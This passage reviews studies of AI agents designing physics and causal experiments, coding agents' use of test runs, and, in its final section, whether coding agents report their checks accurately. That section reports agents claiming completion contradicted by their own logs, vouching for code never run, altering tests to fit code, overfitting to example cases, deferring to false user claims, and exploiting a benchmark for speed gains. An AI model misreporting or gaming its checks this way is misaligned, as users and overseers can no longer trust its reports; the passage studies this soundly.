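Suppose the plate contains a glued joint. Both the plate and the joint resist the flow of heat, and under steady heating their resistances add up. If the plate has thickness L and conductivity k, and the joint has resistance R, the total is L/k + R. The agent's simulator has no joint, so it can match this total only with a lower conductivity, k′:

L/k′ = L/k + R

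If the plate's own resistance is 100 units and the joint adds 14, the fitted conductivity is 100/114 of the true value, or 12 percent too low. One of the benchmark's example tasks has an error of this size, although the fitted curve looks nearly perfect on a graph.

The residuals, the differences between the data and the fit, can reveal an inadequate simulator. With an adequate one, they look like random thermometer noise. In the example, they follow a clear pattern and reach about 25 times the noise. They are still easy to overlook because the noise in these tasks is at most 0.1 degrees.

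Repeating the same experiment would not correct the error. The fitting program calculates its ranges as if the simulator were exactly right, so more data of the same kind would only narrow the range around the wrong value. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) showed in *Learning about Physical Parameters* that ignoring the gap between a simulator and reality can make estimates biased and overconfident.

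### Scoring a range

The benchmark uses the interval score. For a range from l to u and a true value y, all converted to base-10 logarithms, the score is

IS = (u − l) + (2/0.05) × max(l − y, 0) + (2/0.05) × max(y − u, 0)

The first term is the width of the range. If the true value lies outside the range, the score also includes a penalty of 40 times the gap between the true value and the nearer end. A lower score is better. These are the scores for four possible answers when the true conductivity is 0.70:

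| Range | Width | Distance missed by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 to 0.72 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 0.35 to 1.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 to 1.75 | 0.34 | 0.058 | 2.66 |
| 1.15 to 1.25 | 0.036 | 0.216 | 8.66 |

In the third row, the width is log(1.75/0.80) = 0.34 and the miss is log(0.80/0.70) = 0.058, so the score is 0.34 + 40 × 0.058 = 2.66. The vague answer in the second row scores much better than the confident wrong answer in the fourth.

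The factor of 40 makes an honest 95 percent range the best strategy. Moving one end of the range outward by a small distance d adds d to the score, but subtracts 40d if the truth lies beyond that end. The move is worthwhile if the truth has more than a 1 in 40 chance, or 2.5 percent, of lying there. The best range therefore leaves a 2.5 percent chance beyond each end.

Coverage, a simpler measure, is the share of ranges that contain the true value, which should be about 95 percent. A model could reach that figure with uselessly wide ranges, so coverage has to be read together with the interval score.

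### Results when physics is missing

The next table gives results at default settings, in percent. Every column except the controls column covers the 38 tasks with missing physics. The typical error and the typical distance from the middle of a range to its end are medians.

| | Coverage, missing physics | Coverage, controls | Typical error | Typical half-width | Named the missing effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
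| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99 | 100 | 0.2 | 2 | 89 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 99 | 0.2 | 3 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62 | 100 | 17 | 8 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56 | 100 | 17 | 5 | 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49 | 99 | 19 | 6 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39 | 95 | 17 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 96 | 18 | 3 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22 | 88 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 20 | 90 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

A model could do well when a simulator is missing physics by distrusting every simulator and always giving wide ranges. The controls, in which the simulator was adequate, rule this out for Fable and Astra, which gave narrow, correct ranges there. The controls also show that the other models could carry out the measurement.

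The other seven models had almost the same typical error, between 17 and 20 percent. Models that gave wider ranges generally had higher coverage, so Opus 5.5 seems to have done better than Gemma largely because its ranges were wider, not because it measured the properties more accurately.

Good predictions didn't prove that the agents' property values were correct either. The agents also had to predict a measurement at three times the permitted heater power and duration. Astra and the current Claude models always gave a range that contained the result, even when their property values were wrong. This success rate doesn't measure how wide the ranges were, however.

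### Diagnosis and correction

Models that noticed a missing effect did not always give a range that contained the true value. When Opus 5.5 named the effect in its conclusions, its ranges contained the true value 77 percent of the time, compared with about 54 percent when it didn't (calculated from its overall rate). For Astra, the figures were 100 and 82 percent. Astra named side heat loss in only 1 of 33 attempts, but its ranges on those tasks still contained the true value 85 percent of the time.

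A similar gap appears in engineering. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt (2026) had agents build and fit models of physical systems. In 39 cases, the agent delivered a model whose error was too large even on the data used to fit it. Agents could detect this with a single division, by comparing the error with the stated noise. Some missed or misjudged the comparison, but at least as many made it and delivered the model anyway.

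Astra and Fable corrected the error by finding conditions in which the flawed simulator was accurate. In one example, the plate's conductivity rose with temperature, but the simulator assumed it was constant. The task asked for the conductivity at room temperature, which was 0.70. Opus 5.5 ran only experiments that heated the plate strongly, and reported a range of 0.80 to 1.75 (the third answer in the scoring example). Astra also ran experiments with gentle heating, in which the conductivity hardly changed, and reported 0.68 to 0.72 (the first answer). Opus could have done much better with the data it had, because a straight line through its two fitted values gives 0.71 at zero heating.

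Testing for other effects requires different experiments. A short experiment can end before much heat escapes through the sides of the plate, and an experimenter can use thermometers inside the plate to locate a joint and measure the conductivity on either side of it.

Astra ran an experiment at half the initial power or less in 70 percent of attempts, compared with 8 percent for Opus 5.5. Astra based its final answer on a single set of data 96 percent of the time, typically one that the simulator matched to within 1.4 times the noise. Opus more often combined data that the simulator could not match, typically missing by 21 times the noise. Opus also stopped after an average of 2.1 of its four experiments, while Astra used all four.

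Running a gentle experiment helps only if the agent then relies on it. Sonnet 5.5 ran a gentle experiment in 48 attempts, but in 37 of them its final fit still used data that the simulator did not match. Its coverage in those 37 attempts was 49 percent.

### Telling the models what to do

Weston and colleagues added hints to the prompt for the three Claude 5.5 models. In one hint, they explained that the fitting program's ranges assume a perfect simulator, and told the models to widen them if the evidence showed otherwise. Coverage changed by no more than about one percentage point. The models may still be willing to give wider ranges, because the instruction applied only if they recognized that the simulator was inadequate. Many of the tasks also already required ranges that allowed for an inadequate simulator.

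Another hint described Astra's strategy, which was to find conditions in which the simulator is accurate, confirm the fit, and use only those data. The hint improved the interval scores by factors of 1.6 to 2.5, and a repeat on new tasks gave similar gains. But coverage rose by only 0 to 7 points, because the ranges became narrower as the estimates became more accurate.

The strategy worked best when it required one change. With the hint, Opus 5.5's coverage rose from 73 to 98 percent on tasks with temperature-dependent conductivity, where the only change needed is gentle heating. On tasks with side heat loss, coverage fell from 35 to 32 percent.

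### More reasoning and its cost

Long reasoning often made models less likely to abstain on incomplete problems, but here it greatly helped the Claude 5.5 models. The table shows results on the tasks with missing physics.

| Model and reasoning setting | Coverage | Tokens written per attempt | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, default | 62% | 3,500 | $0.14 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 76% | 5,100 | $0.28 |
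| Opus 5.5, extra high | 97% | 47,200 | $1.54 |
| Opus 5.5, maximum | 93% | 75,700 | $2.96 |
| Haiku 5.5, default | 49% | 7,400 | $0.01 |
| Haiku 5.5, maximum | 90% | 95,800 | $0.09 |
| Fable 5.2, low | 80% | 2,800 | $0.24 |
| Fable 5.2, default | 99% | 20,800 | $1.56 |
| Astra, default | 94% | 3,300 | $1.04 |
| Astra, maximum | 100% | 19,200 | $3.10 |

At the extra high setting, Opus 5.5's interval score was 28 times better than at its default. Coverage was lower at the maximum setting mostly because some attempts reached the limit on how much text they could use before submitting an answer, which counts as a miss. When the researchers doubled the limit for those attempts, coverage rose to 99 percent.

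Even with more reasoning, Opus did not take the same approach as Astra. At the maximum setting, it named the missing effect in 93 percent of attempts and nearly always relied on one set of data, but it ran a low-power experiment in only 18 percent. It had become much better at deciding which of its data to trust and how wide to make its ranges, but not at designing experiments that suited the simulator.

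Length alone does not explain the improvement. Qwen3.8-27B wrote about 70,000 tokens per attempt by default, nearly as many as Opus at its maximum setting, but its coverage was 38 percent. Higher reasoning settings did not detectably improve the interval scores of Sonnet 4.5, Gemma or Muse, though Sonnet 4.5 and Muse reasoned only slightly longer at those settings.

Results at the default setting are therefore weak evidence of what a model can do with more time. They matter in practice because many users never change the setting, and users can't tell from a model's confidence whether its range is right.

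The benchmark covers only one kind of measurement, and its four missing effects are well-known pitfalls of the method, so a model may have read about all of them. In new research, the missing effect may be one that nobody has described, and real equipment can drift or fail in ways that the simulated sample does not. No people took the test, so it is unclear how a trained experimenter would compare.

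### Other tests of agent-designed experiments

Two studies from other fields disagree about whether agents mainly fail to collect the right evidence or fail to use it.

In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to find which variables directly affect an outcome, using a limited budget for observations and experiments. Suppose A affects the outcome only through B. Changing A still changes the outcome, so A can look like a direct cause. A controlled experiment that changes A while holding B fixed shows that A has no direct effect.

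Claude Sonnet 4.6 found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 cases when the researchers supplied data from controlled experiments, and in 9 of 15 when the data came from uncontrolled ones. Agents rarely ran controlled experiments themselves. In one comparison, a budget 125 times larger raised the share of fully correct answers from 17 to 78 percent, but only 15 percent of attempts at the larger budget included a controlled experiment. GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without being told to and got every case right. Three other models started running them when given a written five-step procedure, and got 87, 73 and 40 percent right.

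The study attributes 94.4 percent of errors in its main setting to poor experimental design. This attribution probably understates failures of analysis. In 80 percent of the attempts with stored observations, the agent already had enough data to identify the causes but never ran the calculation that would have done so.

Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, found that agents usually had the evidence they needed to make a diagnosis. Seven models, the newest of them Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, ran experiments on simulated networks of 20 invented genes to find a hidden fault. About 24 percent of their experiments could distinguish the true fault from a rival explanation, compared with 19 percent of experiments chosen at random. In networks where such experiments existed, 91 percent of attempts included at least one, but only 30 percent of those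 attempts ended in the right diagnosis. One agent ran three experiments that all counted against a particular gene, ran 14 more, and then blamed that gene.

When the models were given a full record of experiments and told what each explanation predicted, they chose the right explanation 88 to 100 percent of the time. Without the predictions, they did so 51 to 74 percent of the time. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) reports a similar weakness in chemistry, where weaker models could often identify the plausible reaction mechanisms but were less reliable at predicting how the results of those mechanisms would differ.

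Gogleva and colleagues also tested directly whether models notice an uninformative result. They showed each model two explanations whose predictions differed by less than the measurement noise, and allowed "undetermined" as an answer. The models chose "undetermined" only 30 to 53 percent of the time. Otherwise, they usually picked the explanation whose prediction was slightly closer to the result.

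The two studies probably disagree because their experiments work differently. In the gene networks, about one experiment in five was informative, so an agent that tried many genes would find useful evidence by chance. A controlled experiment in *Causal Discovery Bench* requires the agent to hold the right variables fixed, which it is unlikely to do by accident.

Agents can also keep testing something they have already settled. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models 60 noisy measurements to find the best of 160,000 simulated protein variants. On the main set of variants, two simple scripted strategies used 24 and 38 percent of their measurements for repeat measurements. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used 75 to 94 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used 14 percent and often picked a winner after a single reading. All five models ended with a worse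 choice than either script.

The three models that repeated too much still used half to nearly all of their measurements on repeats when every reading was exact, so noise does not fully explain the repetition. Giving them a summary of their readings hardly changed the share of repeats, but giving them a list of untried variants reduced it. This suggests that they repeated measurements mainly because they had run out of ideas for new variants.

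## When does running code help a coding agent?

A coding agent can often do an experiment in seconds by running the program it is working on. Agents that fix bugs usually work in a loop. They read the bug report and the code, edit the code, run tests, and use the results to decide whether to revise the edit or submit it. Checks that an agent chooses and runs on its own work are called self-verification.

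With these checks, the agent has to wait for the tests to run, and their output uses up some of the limited text the model can read at once. Someone also has to install the right software for each project. Lin and colleagues studied whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks by having agents attempt 200 bug repairs with and without running code.

### Forbidding, rationing and pricing test runs

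Lin and colleagues began with 7,745 public trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of an agent's actions and the outputs it received during one task. The agents ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task, from 2.0 for GPT-5.2 in one agent program to 18.7 for Claude 4 Sonnet in another.

For the main experiment, they used bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source Python projects, with tests that decide whether a repair works. Three agents attempted each of the 200 bugs under five conditions, for a total of 3,000 attempts. Claude Code used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex used GPT-5.2, and the open-source OpenCode used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much weaker model. These are the percentages of bugs they fixed:

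| | Running forbidden | Budget of one test run | Budget of three | No limit, but told that runs cost money or time | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 63.5 | 62.5 | 63.5 | 65.0 | 65.5 |
| Codex | 73.5 | 70.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 74.0 |
| OpenCode | 10.0 | 15.5 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 10.0 |

Forbidding test runs lowered the success rate of the two commercial agents by an average of 1.25 percentage points, which was not significant. Claude Code used 56 to 62 percent fewer tokens and took about half as long. Codex used at most 14 percent fewer tokens, because most of its tokens went to things other than running tests.

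Running code may still be useful, even for the bugs in this experiment. The commercial agents made 5 more repairs with it than without it in 400 pairs of attempts, and a rough 95 percent interval for the difference extends from 2 percentage points worse to 4 points better. If the true benefit is 1.25 points, running code is worthwhile when an unfixed bug costs more than 80 times as much as the extra tokens and time. If the benefit is 4 points, the threshold falls to 25 times. Many companies would probably pay for the tests in either case.

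The ban was also incomplete, since it consisted of an instruction and missing software packages. Claude Code still tried to run tests about 0.8 times per bug and got a usable result about half the time. When the researchers blocked the test commands outright on 100 bugs, Claude Code fixed 63, compared with 67 when it could run them freely. That gap is larger but could still be due to chance.

The agents also often exceeded their budgets. With a budget of one test run, Claude Code started about six per bug and OpenCode about twelve. OpenCode did best with that budget, and Lin and colleagues suggest this is because long test outputs overwhelm a model that can't read much text at once. But OpenCode started slightly more test runs with that budget than with no limit, so the improvement can't have come from fewer test runs.

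### Why did running code add so little?

One reason is that the agents could usually find the fault by reading. Among the tasks Claude Code solved both when it could run code and when it couldn't, it ran code before its first edit in 55 percent, but only about half of those runs gave any clue to where the fault was. It edited a correct file in at least 97 percent of these tasks under either condition. The bugs it failed to fix under both conditions are a better test, since fixing a bug usually requires editing the right file. For those bugs, it still chose a correct file about 85 percent of the time under each condition.

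The commercial agents also edited the code only once in 54 to 66 percent of their attempts. In those attempts, running tests after the edit could only confirm it or miss its faults.

Most of the commercial agents' failed repairs had passed the agent's own tests, probably because the agent bases its test and its repair on the same understanding of the bug. For example, suppose a program prints early years wrongly, and the bug report mentions the year 476. An agent that fixes and tests only that year won't discover that the year 5 still prints wrongly.

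Familiarity with the projects may also have helped. Models have probably seen much of the code of popular projects like Django in training, and perhaps the official repairs. Lin and colleagues argue against simple memorization because Claude Code wrote identical repairs with and without test runs in only 24 percent of cases, and Codex in 1 percent. They also note that OpenCode's model was trained before the release of SWE-bench Verified, the source of half the bugs. But Verified was selected from an older collection of bugs that developers had already fixed, so the model could have seen those repairs.

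### Tests that agents write themselves

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied a narrower behavior, writing new test files. On 500 SWE-bench bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote at least one test file in 83.6 percent of its attempts and fixed 74.4 percent of the bugs. GPT-5.2 did so in only 2.4 percent of attempts and fixed nearly as many bugs, 71.8 percent. Kimi K2 Thinking did so in 97.6 percent of attempts and fixed 63.4 percent of the bugs.

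Many of these files were more like measurements than tests. A test usually contains assertions, which fail if a result differs from an expected value. The agents more often wrote statements that only print a value. In the tasks it solved, Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 print statements and 5 assertions. Printing a value can help an agent understand unfamiliar code, but the agent must notice for itself if the value is wrong.

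The researchers also changed the prompts of four models to encourage or discourage new test files:

| | New instruction | Bugs fixed before | Bugs fixed after | Change in tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 317 | 304 | −49% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 300 | 291 | −33% |

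None of the differences in bugs fixed is statistically significant. Chen and colleagues warn that this does not establish that the prompts were equally effective, since Kimi's true loss could be as large as 6.4 percentage points. The agents could still run a project's existing tests or try short pieces of code, so the study shows little about what would happen if they couldn't run code at all.

GPT-5.2's total did not change with the new prompt because it fixed 27 bugs that it had previously failed to fix and failed on 27 that it had previously fixed. It attempted each bug only once per prompt, so ordinary variation between runs may account for most of these differences.

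### Can careful reading replace running?

In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) tested how much an agent can work out about code without running it. In their main task, the agent has to say whether two repairs for the same bug would pass and fail the same tests. It can search and read the whole project, including the tests, but can't run them.

One pair of repairs to Django was meant to print the last two digits of early years, such as 76 for the year 476. The first repair uses a function called "format" to write the year with four digits, then keeps the last two. The second takes the remainder after dividing by 100. The first repair crashes because this part of Django has its own "format" function, which expects a date instead of a number. Without that detail, both repairs seem to print 76, and an agent that reasoned freely called them equivalent.

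The agent found this when it had to fill in a template before reaching a conclusion. In the template, it had to state what each repair changes, trace the code for every test, and say whether the test will pass with each repair and why. Ugare and Chandra call this semi-formal reasoning, because it is structured like a proof but uses ordinary language that no program can check.

The table gives accuracy in percent. A fault-finding answer counts as correct if the agent's first five guesses include every place that needed changing.

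| Task | Model | Free reasoning | With template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two repairs (170 difficult pairs) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.2 | 88.8 |
| Compare a repair with the official one (200 pairs) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.0 | 93.0 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5 | 91.5 |
| Find the fault from a failing test (90 bugs) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 43.3 | 47.8 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.1 | 30.0 |
| Answer questions about code (15 questions) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.3 | 87.0 |
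| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.2 | 84.8 |

The template clearly helped the agent compare repairs, though it made the agent take two to three times as many steps. Its effect on the other tasks was less consistent, and 15 questions are too few to conclude much.

The 93 percent figure applies to an easier problem than ordinary bug fixing, because the agent could compare the new repair with one known to be correct. Such comparisons are useful for training models, where developers want to score many repairs without installing every project. When a project is already installed, running its tests gives the same information without the risk of reasoning errors.

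Ugare and Chandra found three main kinds of remaining error on this task. Sometimes the agent assumed what a function would do instead of following the code all the way through. Sometimes it noticed a difference between the repairs but wrongly dismissed it as irrelevant to the tests. In other cases, it didn't have an outside library's code and guessed a function's behavior from its name. More careful reading could correct the first two, but the third needs an empirical check because the information isn't in anything the agent can read.

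### Different models have different habits

Models with nearly the same success rate can check their work in different ways. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, used a program to classify the actions in 143,209 trajectories from 117 models. They found 60 pairs of agents that used the same surrounding software and had success rates within one percentage point of each other. The agents in every pair differed clearly on at least two of six measures, such as the number of actions or test runs. When the researchers split one agent's attempts into two groups and compared them, differences this broad appeared only 6.4 percent of the time.

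The researchers also looked closely at three tasks, which they chose because Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved them in all five attempts. On one, Opus averaged 62 actions and 12 test runs, while Sol averaged 15 actions and 3 test runs. On another, Opus ran the relevant tests after its last edit, then all the project's tests, and then reviewed its changes. Sol stopped as soon as one relevant test passed. The extra checks made no difference to success on these tasks, but because both models always solved them, the results can't show how often such checks catch an error.

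At a higher reasoning setting, Claude Opus 4.8 put most of its extra effort into reading rather than running tests. When Badertdinov and Golubev raised the setting from low to extra high, the model's searching and reading actions rose from 14 to 27 per attempt, but its test runs rose only from 4.7 to 5.4, a difference that could be due to chance. It also reviewed its changes after the last edit in 67 percent of attempts, up from 13 percent.

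The differences between models were even larger when they built a program from scratch. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) had six models write a small task-management system 15 times each and recorded whether they ever ran its demonstration script. The quality score in the table is the average of Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings out of 10.

| | Ran the demonstration | Quality score |
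|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 8.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 6.6 |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 7.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 40% | 6.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 6.4 |

Canedo concludes that running the demonstration is a good indicator of a model's ability. The table only partly supports this. Haiku ran it more often than GPT-5 but wrote worse programs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash never ran it but scored slightly higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Run rates differ at least as much between companies as between each company's stronger and weaker model, so they may largely reflect how each company trains its models. Canedo's practical advice doesn't depend on this explanation. If an agent has never run its program, someone else should run it before relying on it.

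### The earlier case for more contact with the environment

More than a year before Lin and colleagues questioned the value of running code, Cuadron, Li and colleagues argued in *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) that reasoning models relied too little on feedback. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score 3,908 bug-fixing trajectories from 0 to 10 for overthinking, without telling it whether the repairs worked. A high score meant that the agent planned at length without acting, took several dependent actions without waiting for results, or stopped because of what it predicted would happen.

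Models with higher overthinking scores fixed fewer bugs. This is weak evidence that overthinking causes failure, because smaller models tended to have higher scores and would probably have fixed fewer bugs anyway. A comparison within one model is more convincing. OpenAI's o1 fixed 21.0 percent of the bugs at its low reasoning setting. When the researchers ran it twice on each bug and kept the attempt with the lower score, the rate rose to 27.3 percent. The score therefore helped predict which attempts would succeed.

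Overthinking in this sense differs from thinking for longer. The o1 model had a higher average overthinking score at its low reasoning setting (2.8) than at its high one (2.4). Letting it call tools in its built-in format, instead of describing its actions in text, lowered the score to 1.1 and raised its success rate from 29.1 to 47.7 percent. Part of the problem may have been an unfamiliar way of using tools.

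These results are compatible with those of Lin and colleagues. An agent that can't run tests can still search the project and read its files, which are also empirical checks. These checks may be essential even if running tests adds little to them. Lin and colleagues also conclude that agents gain more from deeper reasoning than from more frequent interaction, but their experiment can't establish that because they never varied how much the agents reasoned.

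### Checking only selected steps

Lin and colleagues suggest that agents should learn to run code only when the expected information is worth the risk of being misled. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) tested a selective method for the related decision of when an agent should reconsider its next action. The method judges proposed actions before the agent carries them out, but it doesn't decide whether to run tests.

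A small model, trained from Qwen3.5-4B, gives each proposed action a score from 0 to 1. If the score is above a threshold, the agent carries out the action. If not, the agent proposes alternatives, the small model scores those too, and the agent carries out the one with the highest score. These are the results for MiniMax-M2.7 on 500 SWE-bench bugs:

| Method | Bugs fixed | Cost compared with no verification |
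|---|---|---|
| No verification | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Compare alternatives at selected steps | 77.2% | 1.09 |
| Compare alternatives at every step, judged by the small untrained model | 76.4% | 2.26 |
| Compare alternatives at every step, judged by MiniMax itself | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| Make three full attempts and have MiniMax choose one | 75.9% | 3.50 |

The selective method reconsidered only 3.4 percent of steps, or between one and two per bug. The costs exclude the small model's computing, which Zou and colleagues treat as free.

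The saving compared with reconsidering every step is clear, but the gain in bugs fixed is less certain, because it is 1.7 percentage points and success rates varied by about a point between repeated runs. The researchers also chose the threshold using 202 of the bugs, which may have slightly inflated the MiniMax result. With another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, they used a fixed threshold and saw a similar gain, from 72.6 to 74.3 percent.

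An earlier trial suggests that the timing of comparisons between alternatives matters. When comparisons were made only as the agent was finishing its work, they covered 4 percent of steps and the agent fixed 76.6 percent of bugs. When they were made at every fifth step, they covered 21 percent of steps and it fixed 75.0 percent. The researchers ran each version only once, so this is weak evidence. Still, a second look just before submitting a repair plausibly helps, since the agent can't correct a mistake after that.

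### Speed, numerical accuracy and appearance

In the SWE-bench studies, the question is usually whether a Python program gives the right output, and an agent can often deduce that from the code. Other programming questions depend on facts outside the code. For example, the size of rounding errors in a long calculation can depend on the data, and whether a button covers some text depends on how a browser draws the page. Lin and colleagues say that running code may help more with making a program faster or finding security flaws.

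Suppose an agent tries to speed up a program by replacing a search through a list with a lookup table. It can deduce that the table takes fewer steps when the list is very long. But whether the change saves time on a list of 200 items depends on the processor, the memory and the language's implementation, so the agent has to measure it.

Some evidence suggests that measurement helps agents make software faster. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) describes 65 tasks in which agents try to speed up larger software systems. When the researchers gave Claude Code, running a Qwen model, a tool that measures where a system spends its time, its average score rose from 39.4 to 47.7. None of the nine set-ups without the tool scored as high. This was a single run, and the score fell on one system, perhaps because the detailed measurements misled the agent. *HPCAgent-Bench*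 (2026) also reports that agents did worse on both its sets of tasks when they no longer received a score for the speed of their code.

Agents don't always make such measurements on their own. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) compared speed improvements that agents and people proposed for open-source projects. The agents' proposals included tests or other validation less often than people's did. They also tended to justify the change by reasoning about the code, while people more often gave measurements. In a later study, *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026), both groups commonly validated their changes, but neither often gave numbers.

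Even a large measured gain can be misleading. In *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), agents must speed up working but slow programs, and some of the largest gains came from shortcuts that exploited the benchmark. Its scoring therefore combines repeatable speed measurements with hidden correctness tests and a review of each trajectory.

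## Do coding agents report accurately what their checks have shown?

When a coding agent finishes a task, it usually writes a short message about what it changed and whether its tests passed. A user who doesn't read the full trajectory has to rely on that message. The message can be wrong because the agent claims to have run a check that it never ran, or because the check it ran could not have exposed the fault. An agent can also get clear evidence from its checks and fail to act on it.

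### Claiming checks that never happened

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared coding agents' final reports with the records of the agents' work. They gave five models large tasks. Ten required building a complete agent from a written description, such as one that translates scientific PDFs, and five required improving an agent that already worked. A report counted as false only if the model's own commands, files or earlier feedback contradicted it. An honest report about code that later failed hidden tests did not count as false.

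| | Building an agent | Improving an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 50 | 25 |
| Attempts with a final report | 42 | 19 |
| Reports claiming completion | 23 | 17 |
| Of these, contradicted by the record | 6 | 3 |
| Reports admitting partial completion or failure | 19 | 2 |
| Of these, contradicted by the record | 0 | 0 |

Nine of the 61 reports (15 percent) were false. All nine were among the 40 that claimed completion, so more than one in five of those claims were false.

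In four of the six false reports about newly built agents, the model vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its program produced the required output for both example cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. The other two reports contradicted results that the model had already seen. Qwen3.6 called its web research agent complete and validated, and said all its citations resolved. One round earlier, the evaluator had scored both example cases 5 out of 100 and found no matching citations.

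A model can also claim a fix when its tests never started. In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026), a small open model was fixing a bug in Django, a tool for building websites, and edited a function that the test program needed in order to start. The program crashed before it reached either requested set of tests, but the model still reported that it had fixed the bug. In three other attempts at the same bug, another model also stopped the tests from starting but did not claim a fix.

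*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) compared coding agents' final messages with their command logs. It tested 14 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, and each was run 18 times on small programming projects. Parikh counted three kinds of mismatch: claiming that tests passed without running any, running a destructive command without mentioning it, and editing files but then saying almost nothing. Google's Gemini CLI had a mismatch in 5 of its 18 runs and Claude Code in 2, while most combinations had none.

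The count pools all three kinds of error, so the number of false claims about tests could be lower. A score of zero is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because an agent that made one of these errors in 15 percent of its runs would have about a 5 percent chance of making none in 18.

Parikh also tested whether agents would mention evidence against something the user insisted on. In all six of its replies, OpenAI's Codex went along with a false claim without saying that the project's documentation contradicted it. Claude Code, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never did this in six replies each. Gemini 3.5 Flash did it in three of six replies in Gemini CLI and in all six in another program, OpenCode, so the surrounding software may affect whether a model reports a conflict.

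According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's June 2026 system card, which describes a new model's abilities and risks, includes an evaluation in which the model summarizes a coding session with failing tests and unfinished features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.6 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. That is a large improvement in reporting known failures, but the evaluation supplies the failures, so it doesn't measure whether a model would run the checks that reveal them.

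Evidence from ordinary use is less reassuring. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), the same card covers 886 sessions of everyday work at Anthropic with Mythos 5, a restricted model released alongside Fable 5. Mythos 5 sometimes skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. Anthropic describes the later Mythos 5.1 in its card as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, but the example it gives is about following instructions to assert false claims, not misreporting tests.

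### Passing tests that prove little

An agent can report its test results truthfully and still be wrong about its code. In Lin and colleagues' study, most of the commercial agents' failed repairs had passed the agents' own tests. In *AgentSWE*, models built new agents and could test them on two example cases. Eleven of these agents scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples but averaged 9.9 on hidden cases. One of them, which Qwen3.6 built to analyze databases, recognized phrases from the two examples and ran queries written specifically for them, but it failed on all six hidden cases.

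Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, studied why such tests miss errors. Their 17 tasks involved finite element analysis, which calculates how an object bends or stretches by dividing it into many small pieces. Six models attempted each task five times in each of two agent programs. They submitted 926 programs, and 249 of these, or 27 percent, failed an independent evaluation. The researchers then looked for weaknesses in how the agent had checked each of the 249:

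| Weakness | Share of failed submissions |
|---|---|
| The tests left out relevant cases or outputs | 73.1% |
| The tests checked only general properties, such as symmetry | 70.3% |
| The code and the test shared an assumption or error | 28.5% |
| The agent changed the test, or its reading of the result, to fit the code | 12.0% |
| The agent changed the code after testing and did not test it again | 6.0% |
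| The test was too lenient to detect a meaningful error | 4.4% |

A submission could have several weaknesses, so the percentages add up to more than 100. They are also somewhat uncertain, because the three language models that assigned the labels fully agreed on only 104 of the 249 cases, and GPT-6 Astra decided the rest. Hamdi and colleagues did not examine the checks behind correct submissions, and those checks may often have had the same weaknesses.

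In one of the failures with a shared error, Kimi K3 had to calculate the stress in a material that becomes stronger as it deforms. It misread a material parameter and used that misreading in both the program and the expected test results. The program passed Kimi K3's own tests but failed four of the five independent checks.

Here is an invented example of how this can happen. A metal bar starts to deform permanently at a stress of 250 megapascals (MPa). Until then, its stress rises by 200,000 MPa per unit of strain (stretch as a fraction of the bar's length). Its hardening parameter, the rise in stress per unit of permanent strain, is 50,000 MPa. The bar has just reached 250 MPa when a machine stretches it by a further strain of 0.001.

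Suppose the agent wrongly applies the hardening parameter to all the further strain. Its program then gives

250 + 50,000 × 0.001 = 300 MPa

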